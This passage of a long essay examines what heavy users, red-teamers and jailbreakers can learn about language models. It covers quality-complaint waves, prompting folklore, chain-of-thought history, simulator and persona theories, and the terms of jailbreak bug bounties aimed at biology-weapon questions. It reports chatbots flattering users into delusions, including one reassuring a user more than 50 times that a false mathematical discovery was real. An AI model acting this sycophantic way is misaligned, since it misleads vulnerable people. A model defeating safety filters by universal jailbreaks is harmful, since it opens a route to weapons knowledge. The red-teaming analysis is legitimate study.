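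With the change of 4 March, Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed. It announced the change in the program and reversed it when users objected. It had not expected the effects of the other two changes. The bug had passed several reviews by people and programs, as well as automatic tests. The instruction had also passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found a drop of 3 per cent on one test only when it ran a broader set.

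Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves did not cause them. Users were again right that quality had fallen, but those who thought Anthropic had swapped in a weaker model were wrong.

Anthropic's staff also use Claude Code, but some were using a version for testing new features. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug also arose only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Customers together ran far more sessions, which probably made them more likely to encounter the bug, and they needed no special skill with models to notice that Claude had become forgetful. Anthropic later promised that more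 of its staff would use the exact public version.

### Complaints with no known cause

Other waves of complaints have led to no published explanation. In August 2024, many users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse. Anthropic replied that its first investigation showed no widespread problem and that it had not changed the model or the system that ran it. Late in 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had grown lazy and was leaving tasks half finished. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. One developer reported shorter answers when he told the model it was December, but others who repeated the test found no such effect. OpenAI later released a version meant to reduce the laziness.

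An earlier dispute shows how easily even a measurement can mislead. In July 2023, when users were saying that GPT-4 had become stupider, Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied it and suggested that people notice faults they had missed when they use a model more heavily. Days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which seemed to prove the users right. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether numbers were prime had fallen from 98 per cent in March to 2 per cent in June.

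The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really working out the answer. The test showed that the model's behaviour had changed, but not that it had become less capable. The change could well have upset people whose prompts no longer worked, and users who notice a change like this may describe it as a decline.

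Failing to find a cause doesn't prove there was none. If Anthropic had stopped looking in mid-August 2025, that month's complaints would also have stayed unexplained. But complaints can surge without any fault. Answers vary by chance, people give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, and someone who reads that a model has got worse will start watching for mistakes.

### How much a surge of complaints should count

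An example with invented numbers shows how often a surge in complaints would coincide with a real fault. Suppose a fault occurs in 5 per cent of weeks, and complaints surge in 80 per cent of the weeks with a fault and 20 per cent of the weeks without one. Out of 1,000 weeks, 50 have a fault, and 40 of those have a surge. Of the other 950 weeks, 190 also have a surge. So only 40 of the 230 surges, or about 17 per cent, coincide with a fault.

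In this example, users who were certain that something had broken would be wrong about five times out of six. But the company should still investigate, because a fault is more than three times as likely in a week with a surge as in an average week.

The answer depends heavily on how common faults are, which outsiders rarely know. The faults Anthropic described affected at least some users for roughly twelve weeks between August 2025 and April 2026, so 5 per cent is probably too low for that company in that period. If faults occurred in 20 per cent of weeks and nothing else changed, half of surges would coincide with a fault.

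How often a surge in complaints means a fault also depends on what the company counts as a complaint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it counts only reports with an example its engineers can reproduce, and that these surge in 60 per cent of the weeks with a fault but in only 2 per cent of the others. If faults again occurred in 5 per cent of weeks, 1,000 weeks would produce 30 surges with a fault and 19 without, so a surge would mean a fault about 61 per cent of the time. The company would miss more faults but waste much less effort. In 2026 Anthropic credited its discoveries to users who had sent reports through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

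### Advice on how to word a prompt

Many heavy users have firm views on how to get better answers from a model, such as by saying "please", offering it a tip or telling it that it is an expert. A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has tested several of these techniques in a series of reports. The first, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found that politeness sometimes improved a model's answers and sometimes made them worse. Restricting the form of the answer also had mixed effects. The report concluded that it is hard to predict whether a given way of asking will help with a given question.

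In later reports, also from 2025, the group tried threats and offers of money on sets of difficult questions and found no significant overall effect. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject, another popular piece of advice, did not reliably make its answers more accurate.

Telling a model to think step by step used to be good advice. Researchers showed in 2022 that it greatly improved the answers of the models of that time to arithmetic and logic problems. By 2025 many models were trained to reason before answering anyway, and the Wharton group found that asking them to do so brought little improvement and took more time. Someone who learned this from experience in 2022 would have been right then, but would have needed new comparisons to find out that it no longer helped much.

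Chance can easily make useless advice look effective. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. A user asks plainly and gets a wrong answer, then adds a threat and gets a right one. This will happen to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, of the people who try both, and they may well tell others about it. To find out that the threat did nothing, they would have to ask many questions many times, both with and without the threat. The Wharton group did that, but hardly anyone does it at work.

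The Wharton reports mostly measured whether models chose the right answers to exam questions. Their results give no reason to doubt a novelist who tells a model to write like a tired detective and sees the style change. But the same instruction would be a poor way to get the chemistry of a poison right.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI.

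The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted even larger savings than the developers had, so the developers were less wrong than the outside experts, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

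Programmers get plenty of feedback because code either runs or fails, but a developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours never finds out how long it would have taken without it. The code appears quickly, and the time spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes is easy to overlook. METR could see the difference only because it compared many tasks that had been randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

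One weakness of the trial as evidence about heavy users is that more than half of the developers were new to Cursor, the AI programming tool most of them used. They were experts on their own projects, and nearly all had used language models before, but people with hundreds of hours of practice might have worked faster and judged their speed better.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the results were hard to interpret. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them unaided. They probably held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial would tend to underestimate its benefit. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38 per cent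 less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took about 4 per cent less time, and the range for them also included no saving.

METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, so the developers who refused to work without it may have been right. But developers also felt faster in early 2025, when AI was slowing them down, so how fast they feel is weak evidence of whether AI speeds them up.

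### Models that seem to wake up

Some users become convinced that a model has come to life and has singled them out. Miles Klee's *Rolling Stone* article *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (2025) describes several cases. One involved a mechanic in Idaho who had started using ChatGPT for translation and for problems at work. According to his wife, he came to believe that his questions had brought it to life. It called itself Lumina and called him the "spark bearer". Reports like this can't show how often this happens, because journalists look for striking cases.

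People in this position have often spent a lot of time with the model, and they may say that only those who have done the same can judge. But much of their evidence is the model's replies, which depend on what the user has written. Because a model continues the text it receives, a long and tender conversation about a mind awakening is likely to lead to more of the same. Training on people's ratings also pushes models toward agreement, since people tend to like it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering.

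Testimony is evidence only to the extent that the witness would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that after a certain kind of conversation a model has a 90 per cent chance of writing that it has awakened, whether or not it has any experiences. Evidence changes the odds of a claim by a factor equal to the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here that factor is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so the model's statement doesn't change the odds that it has experiences.

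If a model would say a claim is true whether or not it is, asking again doesn't help. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Brooks had enough doubt to ask ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him every time. Each question came at the end of a conversation that had already treated the mathematics as a breakthrough, and each reassurance became part of the text from which the model produced the next one.

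Brooks began to doubt the discovery after he described it to Gemini, another company's model, which had not been part of that conversation. Gemini replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real. His claim was about mathematics, so he could also have asked a mathematician. Someone who believes that a model has awakened has no comparable expert to ask. Opening a new conversation is a weaker check than it seems, because some chatbots keep notes on their users or draw on earlier conversations. Other users with the same experience may have used similar prompts on the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

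None of this shows that models lack experiences. A model's denial has the same weakness as its agreement, because developers can train a model to deny that it is conscious or to say it doesn't know. The mechanic's evidence would have looked much the same whether he was right or wrong, so months of it could make him more certain without making him better informed. The physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands also helped to produce the signs that confirmed his judgement.

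### Testing feedback directly

Kahneman and Klein thought that people need prompt, clear feedback to develop sound intuition, and the cases above broadly fit. But these cases also differ in many other ways. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) varied only the feedback. In the study, 254 Czech speakers, most of them students, saw 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the rest learned this only at the end.

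The group with immediate feedback was right 65 per cent of the time and the other group 55 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The first group's odds of a right answer rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, more than doubling over the session, while the other group did not improve.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, participants did worse the surer they were, and when they felt most certain they were right less than half the time. Some stuck to a mistaken rule and got nearly everything wrong. Many seem to have assumed that the passage that was easier to read was written by a human. Participants with feedback were just as confident on average, but they were usually right when they felt certain.

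How often participants used AI made no significant difference in either group. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, whose best readers were all frequent users, but the two studies measured different things. Milička and colleagues asked how often people worked with AI of any kind, whereas Russell and colleagues' readers used it for writing, and many edited text for a living. An editor who asks a model for a draft and then corrects it knows that the model wrote the draft. Years of this work provide thousands of labelled examples, much like the feedback in the Czech experiment. This would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it.

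People who judge texts from unknown sources get no such labels. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book of being AI-written, and leaves open whether the reviewers can recognise AI prose or only think they can. Reviewers rarely find out whether their accusations were correct, so they may not improve with practice.

On this evidence, heavy use teaches people most when they get quick feedback on the specific judgement they made. The developers in METR's trial knew within minutes whether their code worked, but they misjudged their speed because nothing in their working day measured it. Users who suspect a model has got worse could test this by saving old tasks with their results, rerunning them several times, and asking a colleague to compare the answers without knowing which are new.

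## What probing a model can and cannot show

Someone who has spent a year trying to break a customer-service chatbot may claim that it will give out other customers' addresses, that it does so in one conversation out of a hundred, and that its training in politeness causes this. They may also claim that it is really a prisoner eager to please, and that next year's chatbots will be no better. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, so their year of practice supports some of them much better than others.

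| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | The chatbot has given out a customer's address | One case that other people can reproduce |
| How often it occurs | It does so in 1 per cent of conversations | A sample of conversations, picked without regard to how they ended |
| What causes it | Its training in politeness makes it do so | An experiment that changes only the supposed cause, or a look inside the network |
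| What the model is or wants | It is a prisoner eager to please | A theory that predicts what the model does better than rival theories |
| What future models will do | Next year's chatbots will do the same | A record of earlier forecasts, and a reason to think the cause will last |

Probing a model works best for showing that a behaviour can occur. A single reproducible counterexample, whoever finds it, refutes a developer's claim that its model can't do something. Inie and colleagues used similar logic when they mostly declined to count how many interviewees did what, since a method that only one person uses is still a method people can use. Failing to elicit a behaviour is much weaker evidence that the model can't produce it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". OpenAI's *Techniques to improve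 reliability*, a guide for people who build on its models, similarly warns that if GPT-3 gets a simple logic question wrong, the fault may lie in the prompt.

Experience is a much poorer guide to how often something happens. Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 10,000. A heavy user who has had 2,000 conversations has about an 18 per cent chance of having seen it (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Most users with that much experience will therefore think it never happens, and someone who has seen it once may put the rate at one in 2,000, which is five times too high. A developer that handles a million conversations a day would have about a hundred cases a day to count, provided it could recognise them. Red-teamers have the further problem that their conversations are unrepresentative, because they design them to make the model go wrong.

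Users can test some possible causes of a model's behavior by changing one part of a prompt and running it again. But to test whether something in the training is the cause, they would need to compare the model with one trained differently, which usually only its developer can do.

### Captives, cakes and fortresses

Claims about a model's nature are the hardest to support from a chat window. Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees' metaphors into eight groups. Besides a fortress, people described the model as an object to push into a corner, a vehicle, a landscape, a material to bend, a deity to invoke, a cake with morality baked into it, and a captive or servant. One man said he wanted to "subjugate" models, then asked the researchers not to attribute the remark to him by name.

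Getting a model to obey by treating it as a captive doesn't show that it is one. Someone who didn't believe it was a captive could type the same words, and the model would be just as likely to comply, because it receives only the words. To test the captive theory, a person would have to put the model in a situation where a captive would act differently from anything else the model might be. Even an apparent plea for freedom would not be enough, because a model that has learned from thousands of prison stories can write one without being a prisoner. The mechanic who thought he had woken ChatGPT faced the same difficulty.

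The metaphors may still help people think of things to try. Some also contain a claim that others could check. One interviewee began to describe an "ethics layer" on top of the model, then corrected himself and said the developers had baked it in. An engineer with access to the system could find out which description was right.

### Arithmetic in an adventure game

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020, its most capable version, Dragon, used GPT-3. According to Gwern, GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, but players and other early users found they could get it to solve such problems by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

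Gwern publicised this discovery at the time, so is not a neutral witness, but posts from 2020 confirm the main point. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson (2020) describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers through AI Dungeon. He asked it for a two-step method and prompted it again when it explained the first step badly. He then ran two copies of the model, one to take the next number from the list and one to keep the running total. The setup handled small sums but struggled with large ones. Robertson linked to his transcripts, decided beforehand where to cut off an answer, and reported when he asked GPT-3 to try again.

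One commenter under the post pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a muddled reply recommending a ready-made function. Robertson thought the commenter had given up too soon, and said he had almost quit several times himself. Another commenter predicted that the most shared demonstrations would be those that best hid how much work the human was doing in the prompt, though he saw only a little of that here. Robertson had shown that GPT-3 and a patient person could add up a list together, but it was still unclear how much GPT-3 could do by itself.

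Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, took up that question the following February. They credited Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who had used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, with getting it to break problems into steps. They proposed that a general opening such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" would often be enough, without anyone guiding the model. They reasoned that a model forced to give its verdict at once is like a student without scratch paper. They gave examples but did not measure how often the method worked. The credit shows that the players influenced the paper, which appeared about seven months after their discovery.

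Reynolds and McDonell did measure something that is better evidence that researchers had missed what users knew. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 translated French poorly unless the prompt included examples, and many people concluded that it was learning from the examples. Reynolds and McDonell replaced OpenAI's wording with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. Without examples, this raised one version of GPT-3's score from 18.7 to 33.3 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. When they repeated the test using OpenAI's wording with ten examples, it scored only 27.9, although OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples. They tried only this one task, for lack of time and money. Still, it seems that people who had used GPT-3 a lot could see that its makers had underestimated it.

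### What the research of 2022 added

In January 2022, a year and a half after the players' discovery, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a systematic test. A Google team wrote eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions and placed them in the prompt before each test question, then compared the results with those from the same eight problems with only the answers. On a standard set of school word problems, the worked solutions more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than with the answers alone.

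Wei and colleagues also tested three possible causes on two of their models:

- A model might only need to write down the right equation. Asking for the equation alone hardly helped with the harder problems.
- It might simply need more computation before answering. They had it write a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it extra computation but no words, and it did about as well as with no working at all.
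- The worked solutions might just remind it of relevant knowledge. When the working came after the answer, it again made almost no difference.

The working therefore had to come first and contain the intermediate results, as Reynolds and McDonell's comparison with scratch paper would suggest. Gwern adds a calculation to show why smaller steps could matter so much. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets the whole problem right 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At 99 per cent a step, this rises to 95 per cent.

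None of these tests required training a model or looking inside one. Wei and colleagues only changed the prompts, and a player with access to GPT-3 could have done much the same on a small scale. The researchers' main advantages were sets of problems with known answers, proper comparisons and enough computing power to run thousands of questions.

It is uncertain whether the players influenced this work, and Wei and colleagues may well have reached the method independently. In their main text, they mention neither the game nor the posts, and they cite Reynolds and McDonell only on how results vary with the choice of examples. They trace the idea of solving word problems through written explanations to a 2017 paper by Wang Ling and colleagues. Later in 2022, another group found that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough without any worked solutions, a change that OpenAI reports raised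 GPT-3's score on one set of word problems from 18 to 79 per cent. The group also tested Reynolds and McDonell's sentence and credited them with it, so its work has a documented link to the players.

4chan gamers were apparently the first to find that GPT-3 would solve problems step by step if the story called for it, though nobody had trained it to do so. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists a 2026 article by Reisner about them, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, but "invented" is too strong given the work of 2017.

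The players' success could not show whether GPT-3 was reasoning. Wei and colleagues left that question open, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. In a recent study, a team that included Weiyan Shi removed half of the written steps from models' answers to math questions, and performance barely dropped. The written steps may therefore not be a faithful account of how a model reached its answer.

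The same documents contain some early forecasts, such as a reader's comment under Robertson's post that programming in plain English might not be far off and that the next generation of code-completion tools could transform the work. That was a good prediction for 2020, but it is weak evidence that using GPT-3 made people better forecasters, because nobody tallied all the other users' predictions. Published research also becomes outdated. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but developers have since trained much smaller models to work in steps.

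### "Simulators"

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay about models trained only to predict text. Janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike without being either. In the same way, the model can produce the words of a genius or a fool, depending on the text it has to continue. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra.

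In one of the essay's examples, which Scott Alexander retells in *Janus' Simulators* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a user asked GPT-3 a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a good answer. According to Janus, the model had at first only continued a text that contained the question, without trying to answer it. Janus credited the word "simulator" to "hours of GPT gameplay", and thought that people rarely notice the properties the word explains until they have used such models a lot.

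Hands-on experience with models has produced good observations, but also interpretations that go well beyond them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, Alexander relays janus's report that GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating itself and then wrote that this was an example of text from a language model. Some users took such remarks to mean that the model had worked out what it was. Another possibility is that it was predicting a familiar caption, because websites often use repetitive text to illustrate the failings of language models. Both explanations fit the transcript, and more transcripts of the same kind would not distinguish between them. A developer could test them by training another model without such web pages and seeing whether the remark still appeared.

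*Role Play with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, applied similar ideas to chatbots. Its lead author, Murray Shanahan, was a professor at Imperial College London and a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors were McDonell and Reynolds. The paper cites "Simulators" and uses its vocabulary, so the influence is well documented. Because the two works share authors, it is hard to separate the users' knowledge from the researchers'.

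The *Nature* paper contributed careful argument more than new measurements. It was meant to let people use words such as "believes" and "lies" about a chatbot without assuming that it has a mind like a person's. One of its examples is a guessing game in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. A person who had an object in mind would name the same one each time. This test is better evidence than a striking quotation because anyone can repeat it and it distinguishes between a chatbot that chose an object at the start and one that chooses only when asked to reveal it.

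It is less clear how well janus's theory fits newer models. Janus was writing mainly about models trained only to predict text, but developers now also train chatbots at length to play one particular character. Experience with GPT-3 cannot show how much of the simulator remains after that training.

### "The void" and Anthropic's research on personas

In June 2025 another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, discussed that character in an essay called "the void". Nostalgebraist ran a chatbot on the social network Tumblr from 2019 to 2023, and in 2020 devised a way to read a model's provisional guesses at each layer of its network. This was possible because OpenAI had released the numbers that make up GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. People without formal standing can still have technical skill and access to a model's internals.

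The essay traces the chatbot assistant to a 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers gave a text-predicting model some sample conversations between a person and a helpful AI. No such AI existed yet, so the model had to play a character it had read almost nothing about. According to nostalgebraist, the script described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless but left the rest of its character undefined. Later models could fill in the character from what people had since written about chatbots, including many warnings that AI would turn on its makers.

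Anyone can check the history in nostalgebraist's essay against the 2021 paper. The essay also suggests that alarming predictions about AI could make models behave worse, but nostalgebraist could offer only circumstantial evidence for this causal claim. A proper test would compare models trained with and without texts containing those predictions.

Anthropic published related research within a year. *The Assistant Axis* (Christina Lu and colleagues, January 2026) measured activity inside three openly available models as they played 275 characters. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Lu and colleagues could make a model more or less willing to take on another identity by shifting its activity along this dimension. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical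 ones about AI itself. Many heavy users had noticed that long, intimate conversations changed a chatbot's manner. The researchers showed what was changing inside the network, and that changing it directly altered the behaviour.

The following month, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out a general theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They leave open whether this character accounts for everything the model does or whether some other part of the network could have its own goals. The theory resembles those of janus and nostalgebraist, but even researchers with full access to a model have not yet ruled out rival theories.

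Anthropic's researchers very probably knew "the void", which was widely read among people who work on AI safety. It is much harder to show that the essay changed what they studied, because the idea that a model plays characters had been in print since at least 2022 and the sample conversations the essay discussed were Anthropic's own.

### What researchers and users each lack

A developer's researchers can examine the network, search the training data, and train a second model that differs in only one respect, but users of a closed model such as Claude can do none of this. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine an openly available model, though what they find may not hold for a closed one.

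Researchers may not have spent many hours in unplanned conversation with one model, and a test contains only the questions its designers thought to ask. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on sums, but AI Dungeon players learned more about its arithmetic because they were free to put the sums into a story. A researcher who had spent as many evenings playing the game could have learned the same thing.

These cases support only part of the third premise, that credentialed researchers lack what experienced outsiders know. Researchers were sometimes a year or more behind, but this was because of how people spent their time. The gap closed once someone wrote the observations down, and by then some of the outsiders were publishing research themselves.

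The fourth premise, that the knowledge bears on safety and policy, holds best for claims about what can happen. A regulator who hears that a chatbot has encouraged one user's delusions knows what to look for. To decide whether to restrict the chatbot, the regulator also needs to know how often this happens and whether the chatbot is the cause. That requires the developer's records and some comparison with people who don't use the chatbot.

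### Immersion as a method

Some people who spend months with a single model would object that long, attentive conversation is itself a way of studying models, not just a source of tips for people who run experiments.

The best argument for this comes from the study of animals. Jane Goodall had no university degree when she went to Tanzania in 1960 to watch wild chimpanzees. Within months she saw them strip leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish for termites, when many scientists thought only humans made tools. Nobody had designed an experiment to look for this, and a chimpanzee in a laboratory cage would have had no termite mound. A model's behaviour can also depend on everything earlier in a conversation, so a test made of short, separate questions may not produce the behaviour worth studying. Someone who has read thousands of a model's replies is also more likely to notice an unusual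 one.

Sociologists accept methods like this. Inie and colleagues built their theory from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis about jailbreakers. They stopped when further interviews added little, and they treated unusual cases as just as interesting as typical ones. But they also recorded every conversation, marked more than 2,000 passages and had three people work on the analysis, so that no single person's impression decided the result.

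Many accounts of life with a model lack this discipline, which makes them hard to tell from storytelling. Suppose a user believes that a model has a warm personality which its training suppresses. If the model writes affectionately, the user can say the personality is showing through, and if it writes coldly, that the training is suppressing it. The user can explain either reply this way after the event, so neither is evidence for the belief. A user's beliefs can also shape a model's replies, whereas Goodall's chimpanzees would have fished for termites whatever she believed about them.

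Recorded predictions would largely meet this objection. Someone else could choose 20 new prompts and collect two replies to each, one from the model in question and one from a similar model. The user would then try to pick out the model's reply in each pair. Someone guessing would get about 10 right, and would get 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. A researcher who had read everything published about the model but rarely talked to it could take the same test. If the user did clearly better, and did so again with new prompts, the user would have learned something from the hours of conversation that the researcher hadn't learned from the publications.

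A high score would show that the user knew how the model writes, but not that the user was right about why it writes that way. To support the suppressed-personality theory, the user would have to predict something that people who reject the theory expect not to happen.

It can be too early to ask for predictions, because people first have to notice something worth predicting, and unplanned conversation with a model is a good way to do that. People discovered step-by-step prompting this way before anyone found it by experiment. But others believed it because they could try it themselves and measure the result, and nobody can yet do that for a claim about what a model wants.

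Good records matter more because developers withdraw old models. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-3 that Robertson used, so nobody can repeat his conversation with it. Readers can still see what he typed and what the model replied, and judge how much of the arithmetic came from him.

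## How developers and governments take this knowledge in

Robertson published his conversations with GPT-3, so anyone could learn from them. Much of what people now learn by probing models goes privately to a developer, through a job, a contract or a bug bounty. More comes in through prize competitions, public events and government institutes. These routes admit different people, whose knowledge usually reaches developers and governments in another form, such as a written report, a score or a file of prompts.

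### Hiring

Collins and Evans noted in 2002 that computer companies were less pleased to hear from hackers than from other expert users. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many hackers nevertheless ended up working for such companies. It is a joint project of Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that helps communities find weaknesses in AI. The researchers observed three public events and drew on 26 interviews with people involved in red-teaming, many of which took place in the second half of 2023.

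In the 1980s newspapers and governments mostly portrayed hackers as criminals. By the late 1990s some hackers were publishing the weaknesses they found to press companies to fix them, and in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about computer security. Some hackers then took security jobs, while others became consultants or did legitimate work while still hacking illegally. In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI red team, which looked for offensive and false output as well as ordinary security faults.

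A company that hires red-teamers decides whom to admit, owns what they find and chooses what to do about it. Employees can see more than outsiders, including how the company trained the model, but they may not get to test it until late. "Jasmine", who worked on safety at an AI company (most names in the report are pseudonyms), said her team did a full round of red-teaming only for major releases, because it was expensive and would slow down experiments. Another interviewee, an auditor, thought findings might lead to some additional training but would never justify retraining a large model from scratch, which costs millions of dollars.

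Singh and colleagues also found that people who know a system well tend to look for kinds of failure they have already seen. But a red-teamer who knows too little has trouble deciding where to begin. Most of this work is confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what it has changed.

### Contracts for outside testers

In September 2023 OpenAI set up a network of outside experts from many fields that it could call on to test its models. Under contracts for this kind of work, the company picks the testers and normally pays them. It may give them access only to the public chat page, or it may give them a version of the model without moderation. The testers hand over their prompts, the model's answers and their opinion of what is harmful.

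Testers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which most of Singh and colleagues' interviewees accepted in exchange for access to unfinished models. But the agreements sometimes kept knowledge from the company, because contractors who also campaigned publicly about AI often chose not to tell it about a safety problem. They feared that once they had reported the problem, writing about it later would break the agreement.

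Contractors rarely heard what the company had done with their findings. "David", an expert in auditing algorithms, learned that a developer might use his group's prompts to update its safety filters, and gathered that it might revise its content policy, but he never found out whether it did either. This lack of feedback hurts testers' skill as well as their morale, because they can't learn which of their findings were real, new or important.

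Others found the work rewarding. "Emma", an academic who had tested models for several companies, said she learned something from each one that helped with the next. She also had a university salary, and acknowledged that temporary contracts without benefits were different for people who relied on them for their income.

Companies can also hire large numbers of people through websites that pay by the task. In 2022 Anthropic asked such workers to make a model behave badly and let them decide what counted as harmful. The pay rewarded speed, and some workers saved time by reusing the same template, with little thought for whether the results would be useful.

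### Bug bounties

Google, Facebook and other companies were paying outsiders to report software faults by the early 2010s. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks was invitation-only at first, and the company later let people apply. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a further round, with up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system the company had not yet released. That round started with people who had taken part before.

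Anthropic and OpenAI now run standing programmes that focus on biological weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a bounty for one model into a permanent scheme. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and from OpenAI (2026).

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
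| What they attack | A free copy of the latest model and its filters | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July |
| What they must achieve | Detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, and perhaps less for a partial one |
| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement |

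Neither company requires a degree. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. For its April bounty, it also invited people from a vetted list of trusted testers (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). A self-taught jailbreaker can therefore get in, but has to persuade the company first, which is easier for someone who is well known or has earned earlier bounties.

The task is narrow. In OpenAI's 2025 version, testers had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry in a new conversation. The April 2026 version had five questions, all on biology, and the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. OpenAI writes the questions and marks the answers, so a tester who is skilled at probing models could win without knowing enough biology to tell whether the answers were correct.

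These terms are a sensible way to buy one kind of knowledge, but testers earn nothing under them for anything else they notice. OpenAI runs separate bounties for other safety and security problems, and Anthropic sends ordinary software faults to another programme, so testers first have to decide what sort of fault they have found.

What testers learn mostly stays with the company. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, and they may not name other participants. Anthropic may keep, share or publish their submissions indefinitely, with no further obligation to them. The people who swapped screenshots in 2022 improved by building on each other's prompts, and testers under these terms can't do that openly. The secrecy has a good reason, because publishing a working jailbreak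 could help somebody make a weapon. Even one that Anthropic has fixed might still work on another company's model.

The trial of Anthropic's filters provides the clearest record of what a bounty changed. Participants revealed a programming error and a weakness in the company's marking scheme, and both are public because Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic said the later round on an unreleased system would help it test the stricter safeguards it was preparing for more capable models. Its 2026 programme covers models that already have those safeguards.

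### Prize competitions

Competitions admit far more people than bounties do. Thousands joined Gray Swan's 2025 contest, but they could score only by eliciting behaviours the organisers had listed in advance.

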